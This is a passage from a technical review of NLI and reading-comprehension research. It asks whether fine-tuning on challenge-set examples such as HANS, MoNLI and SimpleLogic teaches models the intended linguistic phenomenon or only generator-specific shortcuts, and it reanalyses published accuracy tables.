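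*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

By this standard, ESIM's recovery on the negation test after 100 examples looks like elicitation. But it also takes very little information to learn that the last five words of every hypothesis can be ignored, and because the measure uses new examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data, learning that rule would register as a real gain. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) raises a similar objection to inoculation itself. A model may pass because it has learned the phenomenon in general or because it has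 fitted the peculiarities of the fine-tuning examples, and a higher score on more examples of the same kind is consistent with either.

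## How can the score rise without the phenomenon being learned?

ESIM closed its gap on the numerical reasoning test with only 100 examples, and it may have done so by learning something like the three rules that Liu and colleagues found. A program can apply these rules in order without doing any arithmetic, just by checking where the phrases "more than" and "less than" appear.

| Rule | Pairs it covers | Answer | Correct |
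|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence contains either phrase | 1,235 | contradiction | 1,235 |
| The hypothesis contains one of the phrases | 2,664 | neutral | 2,532 |
| Only the premise contains one of the phrases | 3,697 | entailment | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | | 6,233 |

The rules get 82% of the pairs right. A model that always gave the same answer would score 33%, because the test has 2,532 pairs for each label. ESIM labels 72% to 77% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly, depending on the study, so a model that learned only these rules would more than close the gap.

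The rules work because of how the program behind the test makes its pairs. When it swaps the sentences of an entailed pair to get a neutral one, the phrase moves to the other sentence. For about half of the contradictions, it changes the number without adding a phrase. The position of the phrase therefore separates neutral pairs from entailed ones, and a missing phrase means contradiction. (As Naik and colleagues describe the program, the phrase should be in the hypothesis of the entailed pairs, but Liu and colleagues' counts put it in the premise. One of the two papers apparently has the sentences the wrong way round. The shortcut works in either direction.)

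The rules label every neutral pair correctly and 97% of the entailed pairs, but only 49% of the contradictions. Nearly all of their mistakes are contradictions that contain one of the phrases. A model that compares the numbers should have no special difficulty with contradictions, so accuracy for each label would help show whether a fine-tuned model relies on the phrases. Liu and colleagues reported only overall accuracy, so they showed that the shortcut was available and sufficient, but not that ESIM used it.

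Memorised sentences can't explain ESIM's success. Liu and colleagues drew their fine-tuning examples at random from the whole set, and each source sentence appears in three pairs, so some test pairs share a sentence with a fine-tuning pair. But 100 fine-tuning examples can share sentences with at most 200 of the 6,596 test pairs, whereas the same program generated all the pairs.

### A misleading sentence that always comes last

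The same problem had already appeared in the reading comprehension test that adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage, and in that case researchers confirmed that a model was using the shortcut. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, built the test from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. For a question about which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, the right answer is John Elway, and the added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

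To make such a sentence, a program replaces some words of the question with antonyms or other names, chooses a fake answer and turns the result into a statement. It uses the same fake answer for every question of a given type, such as Jeff Dean for any question that asks for a person.

Jia and Liang then trained the BiDAF model from scratch on the original examples together with altered ones. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on paragraphs with a misleading sentence, closing 87% of the gap between its scores on original and altered paragraphs. For a second test, they moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph and replaced the fake answer Jeff Dean with Charles Babbage. The retrained model scored 39.2 and a model trained only on the original data scored 34.3, so 12% of the gap had closed. Jia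 and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

The earlier experiment had changed two things at once, so *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) varied them separately, using a stronger model. The table gives that model's F1 scores.

| Misleading sentences in training | Test: at the end | Test: at the start | Test: in a random place | Test: at the start, new fake answers |
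|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Always at the end, fixed fake answers | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| In a random place, varied fake answers | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The sentence's position mattered much more than the fake answers. Moving the sentence to the start lowered the score of the model in the second row by 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5. Likewise, a model trained with the sentence only at the start scored 79.8 when it was there and 60.2 when it was at the end.

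The last row shows that better training data can remove these two shortcuts. But a program wrote every misleading sentence in both the training and test data by altering the question. A model could have learned to recognise altered questions, and none of these tests would reveal it.

### Changing one thing at a time

For NLI, Ohad Rozen and colleagues developed a more systematic test in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They fine-tuned a model on one set of examples and tested it on another set that covered the same phenomenon but differed in one chosen respect, such as sentence structure or the range of numbers. A model that has learned the phenomenon should do about equally well whether or not the two sets match in that respect.

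They chose two phenomena. The first was dative alternation, the choice between constructions such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The second was numerical reasoning with "more than" and "less than", such as inferring that there are more than 2 apples on the table if there are 3.

1. They picked suitable premises from MNLI's training data, such as "Even our noble Saudi allies aren't willing to lend us their air bases."
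2. They turned each premise into a template by replacing at least four parts of it with blanks, while keeping the words that mattered for the phenomenon, in this case "lend".
3. Mechanical Turk workers suggested six ways to fill each blank. Combining these produced hundreds of premises per template, including "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land."
4. A program wrote hypotheses that differed from the premise only in the phenomenon.

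The premise about Italy entails that the allies have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, and that they have promised to lend some of their land. It contradicts the hypothesis that they have promised to lend Italy, which makes Italy the thing they are lending. The dative pairs have no neutral examples. In the numerical pairs, the premise that a marriage lasted more than 7 years entails that it lasted more than 2, contradicts the hypothesis that it lasted less than 5, and is neutral on whether it lasted 8.

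This produced about 91,000 dative pairs from 28 templates and 602,000 numerical pairs from 30. Rozen and colleagues graded the templates as simple, medium or complex. Simple templates have fewer than 16 words, while complex ones have more than 25 and embed the key verb or number more deeply in the sentence's grammar.

#### Ordinary inoculation seems to work

The BERT model scored 84.7% on MNLI. Before inoculation, it labeled practically every dative pair "entailment", so it got 99.9% of the entailments right but only 2.3% of the contradictions. A model relying on word overlap would do this, since the hypotheses consist almost entirely of words from the premise. It scored 39.8% on the numerical pairs and hardly ever predicted "neutral".

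Rozen and colleagues first fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, on a mixture of all the templates' complexity levels and numbers from 2 to 999. They never used the same template for both training and testing, which is stricter than a random split. Accuracy on the dative contradictions rose to 90% with up to 4,000 examples, while accuracy on MNLI fell by about 2 points. The numerical pairs needed around 10,000 examples, and accuracy on them was nearly perfect after 100,000, but accuracy on MNLI fell by up to 6.5 points. Apart from those losses, both results make it look as if further training can fill gaps in MNLI.

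#### Controlled splits give a different answer

| Difference between training and test | Result |
|---|---|
| Datives: sentence structure | Training on simple sentences worked for simple sentences but much less well for complex ones. Training on complex sentences worked for both. |
| Datives: main verb | A verb that was new to the model made little difference. |
| Numbers: sentence structure | The difference was at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples. |
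| Numbers: range | Accuracy stayed below 70% on new ranges, even after 20,000 examples. |

In the dative experiments, the model applied what it had learned to new verbs, so it had not just memorised how "lend" behaves. But it had learned the alternation only for sentences about as complicated as those it was trained on. A challenge set with one short sentence pattern would not have revealed this limit.

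For the range test, Rozen and colleagues trained the model on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 30 to 49, 60 to 79 and 200 to 299. They changed only the numbers and the words in the templates' blanks. The model did substantially better on the range it was trained on. Its accuracy seemed to level off on the higher ranges, and was much the same on numbers from 1000 to 9999 as on 200 to 299.

A model may score just under 70% without comparing the numbers. Each numerical template has 22 kinds of hypothesis, and for 6 of them the answer appears to be "contradiction" whichever number is larger. For instance, a marriage that lasted 7 years did not last 5 or 9. The other 16 form pairs in which the answer depends on the larger number. A model that handled the phrases correctly but couldn't compare the numbers would get half of those 16 right, for a total of 14 out of 22, or 64%. If the test has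 equal numbers of each label, such a model could reach about 72% by favouring the right labels when it guesses. The model may therefore have learned a good deal about "more than" and "less than", but nothing about size that it could apply to new numbers.

Rozen and colleagues suggest that the model mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers. This is plausible for the range 30 to 49, which has only 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples could include each pair about fifty times. Memorisation explains their earlier experiment less well, because the range 2 to 999 has nearly a million ordered pairs and 100,000 examples can include at most about a tenth of them. If the program drew numbers fairly evenly from that range, the model must have learned something about their order to get almost everything right.

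They conclude that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers. The evidence more clearly supports a narrower conclusion, that BERT does not learn a general rule from a small range of numbers. They did not test the model trained on 2 to 999 with numbers above 999, so they cannot tell whether it would learn one from a wide range.

These results also affect how to read larger surveys of inoculation. *Curriculum* (2022) covers a broad set of linguistic phenomena. As the number of fine-tuning examples grew, a model reached high accuracy on about 64% of them, while 25% showed no significant improvement. The paper concludes that more examples can compensate for many phenomena missing from the large NLI datasets. Some of those successes may be like the one with numbers. *Curriculum* also tests how well models generalise between different splits of the same phenomenon. Richardson and colleagues, whose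 BERT mastered the logic fragments in minutes, also acknowledged that their models might not be generalising far beyond the challenge tasks.

### A test from the same generator

In all these cases, the same procedure generated both the fine-tuning and test examples. Testing on held-out examples rules out memorised answers, but those examples contain the same regularities as the training examples. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned to predict the procedure's labels, which it may be able to do without learning the phenomenon.

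The clearest demonstration is in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). (This is Honghua Zhang, not the Zhang who reweighted SNLI's training examples.) It uses logic puzzles called SimpleLogic, which give some facts about Alice, such as that she is smart, and some rules, such as that if she is smart she is evil. The task is to decide whether a further statement about her follows. The puzzles use a fixed vocabulary of 150 adjectives, require at most six steps of reasoning and no background knowledge, and always have a definite correct answer.

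BERT can solve the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues proved this by setting a BERT model's parameters by hand so that it worked through the rules one step at a time. This version solved every puzzle that took up to ten steps.

Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles from two programs. The rule-first program picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The label-first program decides at random which statements are true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every possible puzzle, but with different probabilities. The researchers divided the 560,000 puzzles from each program into training, validation and test sets. The table gives accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a puzzle needs.

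| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule-first | rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| rule-first | label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| label-first | label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| label-first | rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| both | both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| both | altered label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

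The model trained on label-first puzzles scored 99.9% on two-step puzzles from its own source but 53.0% on those from the other program. A model that had learned to follow the rules would do equally well on both. Training on both kinds didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the label-first program so that there were more ways to prove a statement, accuracy on the six-step puzzles fell to 55.2%.

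Part of the explanation is that simple counts help predict the answer. The more rules a puzzle has, the more likely some chain of them is to prove the statement. In the rule-first puzzles, the answer is "true" well over half the time when there are more than 40 rules. Extra rules can never make a provable statement unprovable, so this pattern isn't a careless mistake in the program. Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning puzzles contain countless such patterns and that nobody could remove them all at once.

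These models were trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles covering the whole space of problems, whereas a typical inoculation experiment uses a few hundred examples. Testing them on puzzles from a second generator exposed the failure, because it produced the same kind of problem with different regularities. Neither a larger sample nor a held-out test set from the original source would have done so.

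### Replacing one shortcut with another

A model may also stop using the shortcut that a challenge set targets without learning what the researchers wanted it to use instead. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, tested this with an artificial task whose regularities they controlled. The input was a sequence of ten numbers and the output was 1 or 0. A strong feature, such as whether any two neighbouring numbers were the same, always determined the correct output. A weak feature, the presence of the number 2, often occurred together with the strong one but had no effect on the correct output.

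The two features divide the test sequences into four groups, or cells. The examples are shortened to five numbers, and the last column gives a rough equivalent in NLI, where word overlap is the weak feature.

| Cell | Example | Correct output | Equivalent in NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 12 2 2 4 | 1 | entailed, many shared words |
| Neither | 5 9 11 12 4 | 0 | not entailed, few shared words |
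| Weak-only | 2 4 11 12 7 | 0 | not entailed, many shared words |
| Strong-only | 11 12 3 3 7 | 1 | entailed, few shared words |

Jha and colleagues started with 200,000 training sequences, half from the "both" cell and half from the "neither" cell. A model can label all of these correctly just by looking for a 2. They then added between 0 and 100,000 weak-only sequences, and between 0 and 100,000 strong-only ones. They repeated this for four strong features of varying difficulty, training 1,191 small recurrent networks in total. Each test cell had 10,000 sequences, made from a different set of numbers so that memorising combinations would not help.

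A regression estimated how each type of added example affected accuracy, controlling for training set size and label balance. The coefficients below are standardised, so they can be compared with each other but are not percentage points.

| Added examples | Effect on weak-only accuracy | Effect on strong-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-only | 0.37 | 0.03 (not significant, p = 0.25) |
| Strong-only | −0.14 | 0.46 |

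Weak-only examples taught the networks not to rely on the number 2, but on average did not significantly improve their recognition of the strong feature in examples without a 2. In NLI, weak-only examples are the ones that researchers can easily produce. A template can generate thousands of non-entailed pairs with complete word overlap, as in HANS, while entailed pairs with few words in common usually need a human writer.

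The results behind this average differ greatly between the four features. When the strong feature was the presence of a 1, the networks learned to use it even with only one weak-only example for every 10,000 "both" examples. When the strong feature was a pair of identical neighbours, they stopped relying on the 2 but still didn't use the pair properly, even with equal numbers of weak-only and "both" examples. Jha and colleagues therefore describe their hypothesis as only partly confirmed.

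#### How the replacement happens

The pattern of scores across the cells is some evidence of what rule a network is following. The table shows which cells each of four simple rules would get right.

| Rule | Both | Neither | Weak-only | Strong-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 if there is a 2, otherwise 0 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Always answer 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Always answer 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
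| Answer 1 if the strong feature is present, otherwise 0 | right | right | right | right |

Without any added examples, the networks behaved as if they were following the rule in the top row. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 strong-only sequences, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on the strong-only and "both" cells but stayed flat or fell on the other two. The networks were moving towards answering 1 whether or not there was a 2, which improves strong-only accuracy without any use of the strong feature. Accuracy rose in all four cells together only with more examples.

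Weak-only examples had a similar but more variable effect. A test made up entirely of weak-only sequences would be badly misleading, because a network could get a perfect score by always answering 0. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, so an NLI model can't get a perfect score on it by always answering "not entailed".

Jha and colleagues also observed a pattern that HANS would not reveal. When trained with many weak-only examples, some networks classified the "both", "neither" and weak-only cells perfectly but still failed on strong-only sequences when the strong feature was hard to detect. They may have checked for the strong feature only when the sequence contained a 2, and answered 0 otherwise. An NLI model could similarly learn to check who did what to whom only when the two sentences share all their words, and keep using its old shortcuts everywhere else. Its HANS score would rise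 and its MNLI score would stay the same, just as if it had learned sentence structure in general.

Jha and colleagues limit their claims because their networks had no pretraining and their task had exactly one strong and one weak feature, while real language has many of both. They also kept the initial training set at 200,000 sequences, so they can't say whether the change at 2,000 examples depends on the number of examples or on their share of the data.

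### Do pretrained and newer models behave in the same way?

Pretraining makes some features much easier to use. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) ran similar experiments with the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For example, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical, but changing "wound" to "wounds" makes it ungrammatical. The strong feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and a possible weak feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular.

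For 20 combinations of features, they measured how easily a model could detect the strong feature compared with the weak one, and how many weak-only examples it needed before it solved the task almost perfectly. The easier the strong feature was to detect, the fewer examples the model needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the strong feature was the easier one to detect, T5 used it even if the training data gave no reason to prefer it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends this research to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it the correct ones.

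This makes the results from small networks look less discouraging for a model such as BERT, provided that pretraining has already made the relevant feature easy to detect. Lovering and colleagues warn that otherwise fine-tuning may not have the desired effect. But their tests on English sentences included no examples with only the strong feature, because such sentences are often hard to generate. The tests could show that a model had stopped relying on the weak feature, but not that it would recognise the strong feature when it appeared alone, the case in which Jha and colleagues' networks most often failed.

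The models in the NLI experiments date from 2019 or earlier, but much larger language models can still fit the details of their fine-tuning data. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game where the player combines four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. The test instructions changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. Fine-tuning on correct answers reduced accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%.

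Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, investigated what such a model had learned. They trained Llama and Qwen models on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the instructions gave the moves new names, such as numbers, both models' success rates fell from over 90% to zero. The researchers then kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old names, and the models succeeded at least 90% of the time. So the models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the part of the instructions that had never varied in training.

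Varying the names during training raised success with unfamiliar names to between 84% and 92%. Varying the rules of the card game did not help with larger numbers. On hands that included a number from 14 to 19, none of which appeared in training, Qwen succeeded 2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 3% after training with varied rules. It reached 80% when the training examples included worked steps as well as answers. As with BERT's number ranges, success depended on what varied in training, but here adding worked steps overcame most of the difficulty.

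Training on program-generated data can also teach something more general. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on rule-generated problems made language models better at real questions that require combining several facts. As training went on, the models' written reasoning on those questions contained more correct intermediate answers, even though training rewarded only the final answer.

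## When has such training generalised beyond the examples used?

Some models have applied what they learned from challenge examples to kinds of sentence that were not in the training data. The best evidence comes from experiments with HANS, which tests whether a model accepts any hypothesis made from the premise's words, and from Geiger and colleagues' work on negation.

### Adding HANS-like examples to MNLI

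McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the 30 HANS templates, added them to MNLI's training data, and retrained all four of their models. None of the new pairs appeared in HANS itself. Accuracy rose on the non-entailed pairs, where no model had previously scored above 16%.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI before | MNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26% | 74% | 100% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
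| ESIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 90% | 100% | 100% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% | 84.4% |

All four models still accepted at least 92% of the entailed pairs. BERT and ESIM lost nothing on MNLI.

#### Leaving out some sentence types

To check whether the models had merely memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues ran the experiment five more times. Each time, they left six templates out of the training data and tested the model on those six, so that every template was left out once. The table compares BERT's accuracy on some of the left-out templates with that of BERT trained on MNLI alone.

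| Missing type | Non-entailed example | Non-entailed pairs | Entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
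| Clause after a verb | "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" / "The lawyer saw the banker" | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Clause after "unless" or "because" | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |

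The adverb result is the most impressive. The same run left out both adverb templates, which differ only in that the hypothesis follows with "certainly" but not with "probably". A model that gave one answer to every sentence with an opening adverb would get half the pairs wrong. Presumably BERT had already learned something about these words, and training on the other templates taught it not to treat every clause in the premise as entailed.

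BERT overgeneralised on examples with "unless" and "because". It classified nearly all of them as non-entailment, including the valid inference from "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" to "The banker ran".

Each of the two passive templates was missing from a different training run, and BERT scored 0% on the missing template both times. McCoy and colleagues suggest that when the entailed passives were missing, BERT may have learned from the remaining non-entailed ones that a passive premise always means non-entailment. The other run fits this explanation too, because BERT saw only entailed passives in training and then labelled every non-entailed one as entailment.

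On template types left out of the fine-tuning data, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% for the 15 non-entailed templates but fell from 98% to 73% for the 15 entailed ones. Its overall accuracy on these types was 64%, compared with 55% for BERT trained on MNLI alone. BERT did generalise, but much of the gain on non-entailed pairs came from predicting non-entailment more often for all pairs.

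#### A simpler rule that fits many of the results

BERT may also have learned to reject a hypothesis that puts the premise's words in a different order. This rule gives the right answer for swapped subjects and objects, prepositional phrases and relative clauses, and BERT scored between 84% and 100% on these cases when they were left out of training. The rule gives the wrong answer for both kinds of passive. It would reject "The tourists supported the authors", which follows from "The authors were supported by the tourists", and it would not reject "The senators helped the managers", which doesn't follow from "The senators were helped by the managers".

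Only one of the ten lexical overlap templates clearly goes against this explanation. "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists", and the rule would correctly reject it, but BERT rejected only 8% of such pairs. The rule also can't explain the success with adverbs, because those hypotheses keep the premise's order. So BERT must have learned more than this rule, though the results for prepositional phrases and relative clauses are weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than they first appear.

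#### A test on comparatives

McCoy and colleagues also tried a challenge set by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, which uses comparatives, a construction absent from HANS. If the cat is not nastier than the dog, for example, it doesn't follow that the dog is not nastier than the cat. The set's vocabulary also differs from that of HANS, and many of its sentences are implausible.

After the HANS-like training, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. It classified all the entailed pairs correctly both before and after, so the improvement here did not come simply from rejecting entailment more often. McCoy and colleagues suspect that accuracy on long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short. Rozen and colleagues found a similar limit in their experiments with datives, where training on simple sentences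 helped much less with complex ones.

### Does BERT lack the grammar, or fail to use it?

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) compared two explanations of BERT's failure on HANS. The missed connection hypothesis is that BERT can identify who did what to whom, but MNLI has too few examples showing that this matters for inference. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that pretraining never gave BERT the necessary grammatical information.

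The two hypotheses make different predictions about extra training. If BERT has only missed the connection, a few examples of one construction should be enough and help with other constructions too. If the information is missing, BERT will have to learn each construction separately, from many more examples. Each hypothesis could be true of only some constructions.

#### Swapping subjects and objects

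In their most successful experiment, Min and colleagues used a program to swap the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. For example, the program paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair non-entailment. The researchers did not check whether the new sentences sounded natural or whether every label was right. If the buyer met the seller, for instance, the seller probably met the buyer too, so non-entailment would be the wrong label.

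They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times with each number. The table gives average accuracy. The figures for BERT trained without added pairs are averages over 100 training runs, so they differ somewhat from McCoy and colleagues' results for a single model.

| Test pairs | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| **Lexical overlap, not entailed** | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
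| Swapped subject and object | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunctions | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| **Lexical overlap, entailed** | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| **Subsequence, not entailed** | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| **Constituent, not entailed** | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

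The 405 pairs are about 0.1% of MNLI. They came from ordinary written English, not from templates about lawyers and actors, and all showed the same construction. Yet BERT also improved greatly on relative clauses, prepositional phrases and conjunctions, as the missed connection hypothesis predicts. Min and colleagues conclude that the added pairs led BERT to use grammatical knowledge it already had.

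Two comparisons suggest that the content of the added pairs mattered. In one, the program scrambled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label. This might have taught BERT that word order matters in general, but it produced no reliable improvement. In the other, the program swapped the subject and object of the hypothesis but kept the original MNLI premise. With 1,215 such pairs, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs reached only 44%. The original premise often uses different words from the hypothesis, so these pairs probably contradicted the overlap heuristic less strongly.

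#### The cost on entailed pairs

The gain from 28% to 73% came partly from BERT answering "not entailed" more often, since accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%. Accuracy on overlap pairs across both labels still rose substantially, from 62% to 75%. On pairs testing the subsequence heuristic, BERT also answered "not entailed" more often, but its accuracy across both labels rose only from 52% to 54%. Accuracy on HANS as a whole rose from 57% to 62%.

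#### Passives

BERT got worse at passives after the extra training. Beforehand, it accepted practically every passive pair, valid or not. Afterwards, it accepted 67% of the valid pairs and 87% of the invalid ones, so it was more likely to accept an invalid inference than a valid one.

When Min and colleagues added passive sentences to BERT's training data, its accuracy on HANS's non-entailed passives was still only 1%. They suggest this may be a case of representational inadequacy, meaning that pretraining did not teach BERT enough about the passive and it would need many more examples. However, the added pairs had the passive sentence as the hypothesis, while HANS has it as the premise. BERT did learn both entailed and non-entailed passives when McCoy and colleagues trained it on all the HANS templates, though that could have been memorisation.

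Another possible explanation is that BERT learned a rule about word order. In every pair that swaps a subject and object, the new order makes the hypothesis invalid, so these pairs could teach BERT to reject any hypothesis that reorders the premise. This rule would improve accuracy on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions, where the invalid hypotheses reorder the premise, but reduce it on passives, where the valid hypotheses reorder it.

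BERT can't have followed this rule strictly, since it accepted two thirds of the valid passives while rejecting every pair with the subject and object swapped. It also improved from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the word order stays the same. The added pairs apparently taught BERT some grammar and a general tendency to reject rearranged sentences, but the published averages don't show how much each contributed.

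### Negation and unfamiliar words

Geiger and colleagues tested a different kind of generalisation, from familiar words to new ones. Their dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), has 2,678 pairs in which the two sentences differ by one noun. In 1,202 of them, the noun is within the scope of "not", which reverses the direction of entailment.

A model has little chance to learn from SNLI how "not" affects the relation between two nouns, since only 38 of the training pairs have a negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such pairs, but adding it to the training data made almost no difference, presumably because few of those pairs depend on this effect.

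Much more exposure to negation doesn't solve the problem either. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* describes training larger BERT and RoBERTa models to predict whether the next sentence in a Wikipedia article would contain a negation, using up to 1.67 million examples, before training them on SNLI. Their accuracy on MoNLI's negated test pairs rose from 6% to at most 19.5% for BERT and 21.5% for RoBERTa.

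Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on only 1,002 negated pairs, which raised its accuracy on 200 others from 2.2% to 90.0% with almost no loss on SNLI. The fine-tuning pairs involved people, instruments, food and so on, and the test pairs involved other nouns, so BERT could not succeed by memorising what "not" did to particular words. It could already identify how the nouns were related, as its high score on pairs without negation had shown. The test was fairly narrow, though, since 152 of the 200 pairs concerned dogs or buildings.

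#### Would a model pass by always reversing the relation?

Geiger and colleagues used only negated pairs for both fine-tuning and testing. A model could therefore get every test pair right by working out how the two nouns are related and always giving the opposite answer, without checking for "not". The same model would get every pair without negation wrong.

The fine-tuned models' accuracy on the 1,476 pairs without negation would settle the question, but the paper reports accuracy on those pairs only for the models before fine-tuning. The steady SNLI score offers some reassurance, but few SNLI pairs are likely to differ by just one noun, so a model could reverse its answer on those with little effect on its score.

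Jingyuan Selena She and colleagues provide better evidence with ScoNe, which extends MoNLI's negated pairs. Each original pair has six versions, with up to two negations that may or may not apply to the noun. They took two models already trained on MNLI and similar datasets and fine-tuned them on MoNLI.

| Negation | Example premise | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
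|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The cowboy fell off a horse | 82.0% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 85.4% |
| One, not affecting the noun | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | 86.0% | 87.5% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Two, neither affecting it | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | 81.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 100% |
| One, affecting it | The cowboy did not fall off a horse | 5.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 100% |
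| Two, one affecting it | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not too important | 5.0% | 100% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Two, both affecting it | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | 91.0% | 8.9% | 96.5% | 4.5% |

These models clearly did not reverse every answer, or even every answer to a sentence containing "not". They distinguished a negation that applies to the noun from one elsewhere in the sentence, which is more than MoNLI requires. But the ScoNe paper doesn't specify whether the fine-tuning used all of MoNLI or only the negated half. If it included the pairs without negation, the models would have learned from them when not to reverse. We therefore can't infer from these results what Geiger and colleagues' BERT had learned.

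The generalisation did not extend to the last row, where two negations both apply to the noun and cancel out, so the inference runs in its usual direction. Before fine-tuning, the models got this right because they were ignoring negation. Afterwards they seem to have reversed the relation whenever the noun fell under any negation, a rule that fits all six rows. MoNLI has no pairs with two cancelling negations, so training on it would not correct this mistake. After training on ScoNe as well as MoNLI, both models scored 100% on every row.

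#### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, tested for generalisation between datasets. They took a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and fine-tuned it on HELP, an automatically generated dataset that includes both ordinary and reversed inferences. Its accuracy on MoNLI's negated test pairs rose from 5.3% to 98.7%. Accuracy on the pairs without negation barely changed, from 95.2% to 94.7%, whereas it would have fallen sharply if the model had learned to reverse every inference.

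The results were less favourable on MED, a more varied test that includes words such as "every" as well as "not". Accuracy on reversed inferences rose from 25.8% to 86.3%, so the training did generalise to new data, but accuracy on ordinary inferences fell from 82.1% to 64.5%. Accuracy also fell by 11 points on MNLI and 19 on SNLI.

Rozanova and colleagues also trained a model on the simple monotonicity fragment from Richardson and colleagues' artificial English. This raised its accuracy on MoNLI's negated pairs to 79.6%, and it scored 92.7% on the other pairs. When they trained on the simple and hard fragments together, the model scored exactly 50% on both groups, as it would if it gave every pair the same answer.

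### Looking inside the model

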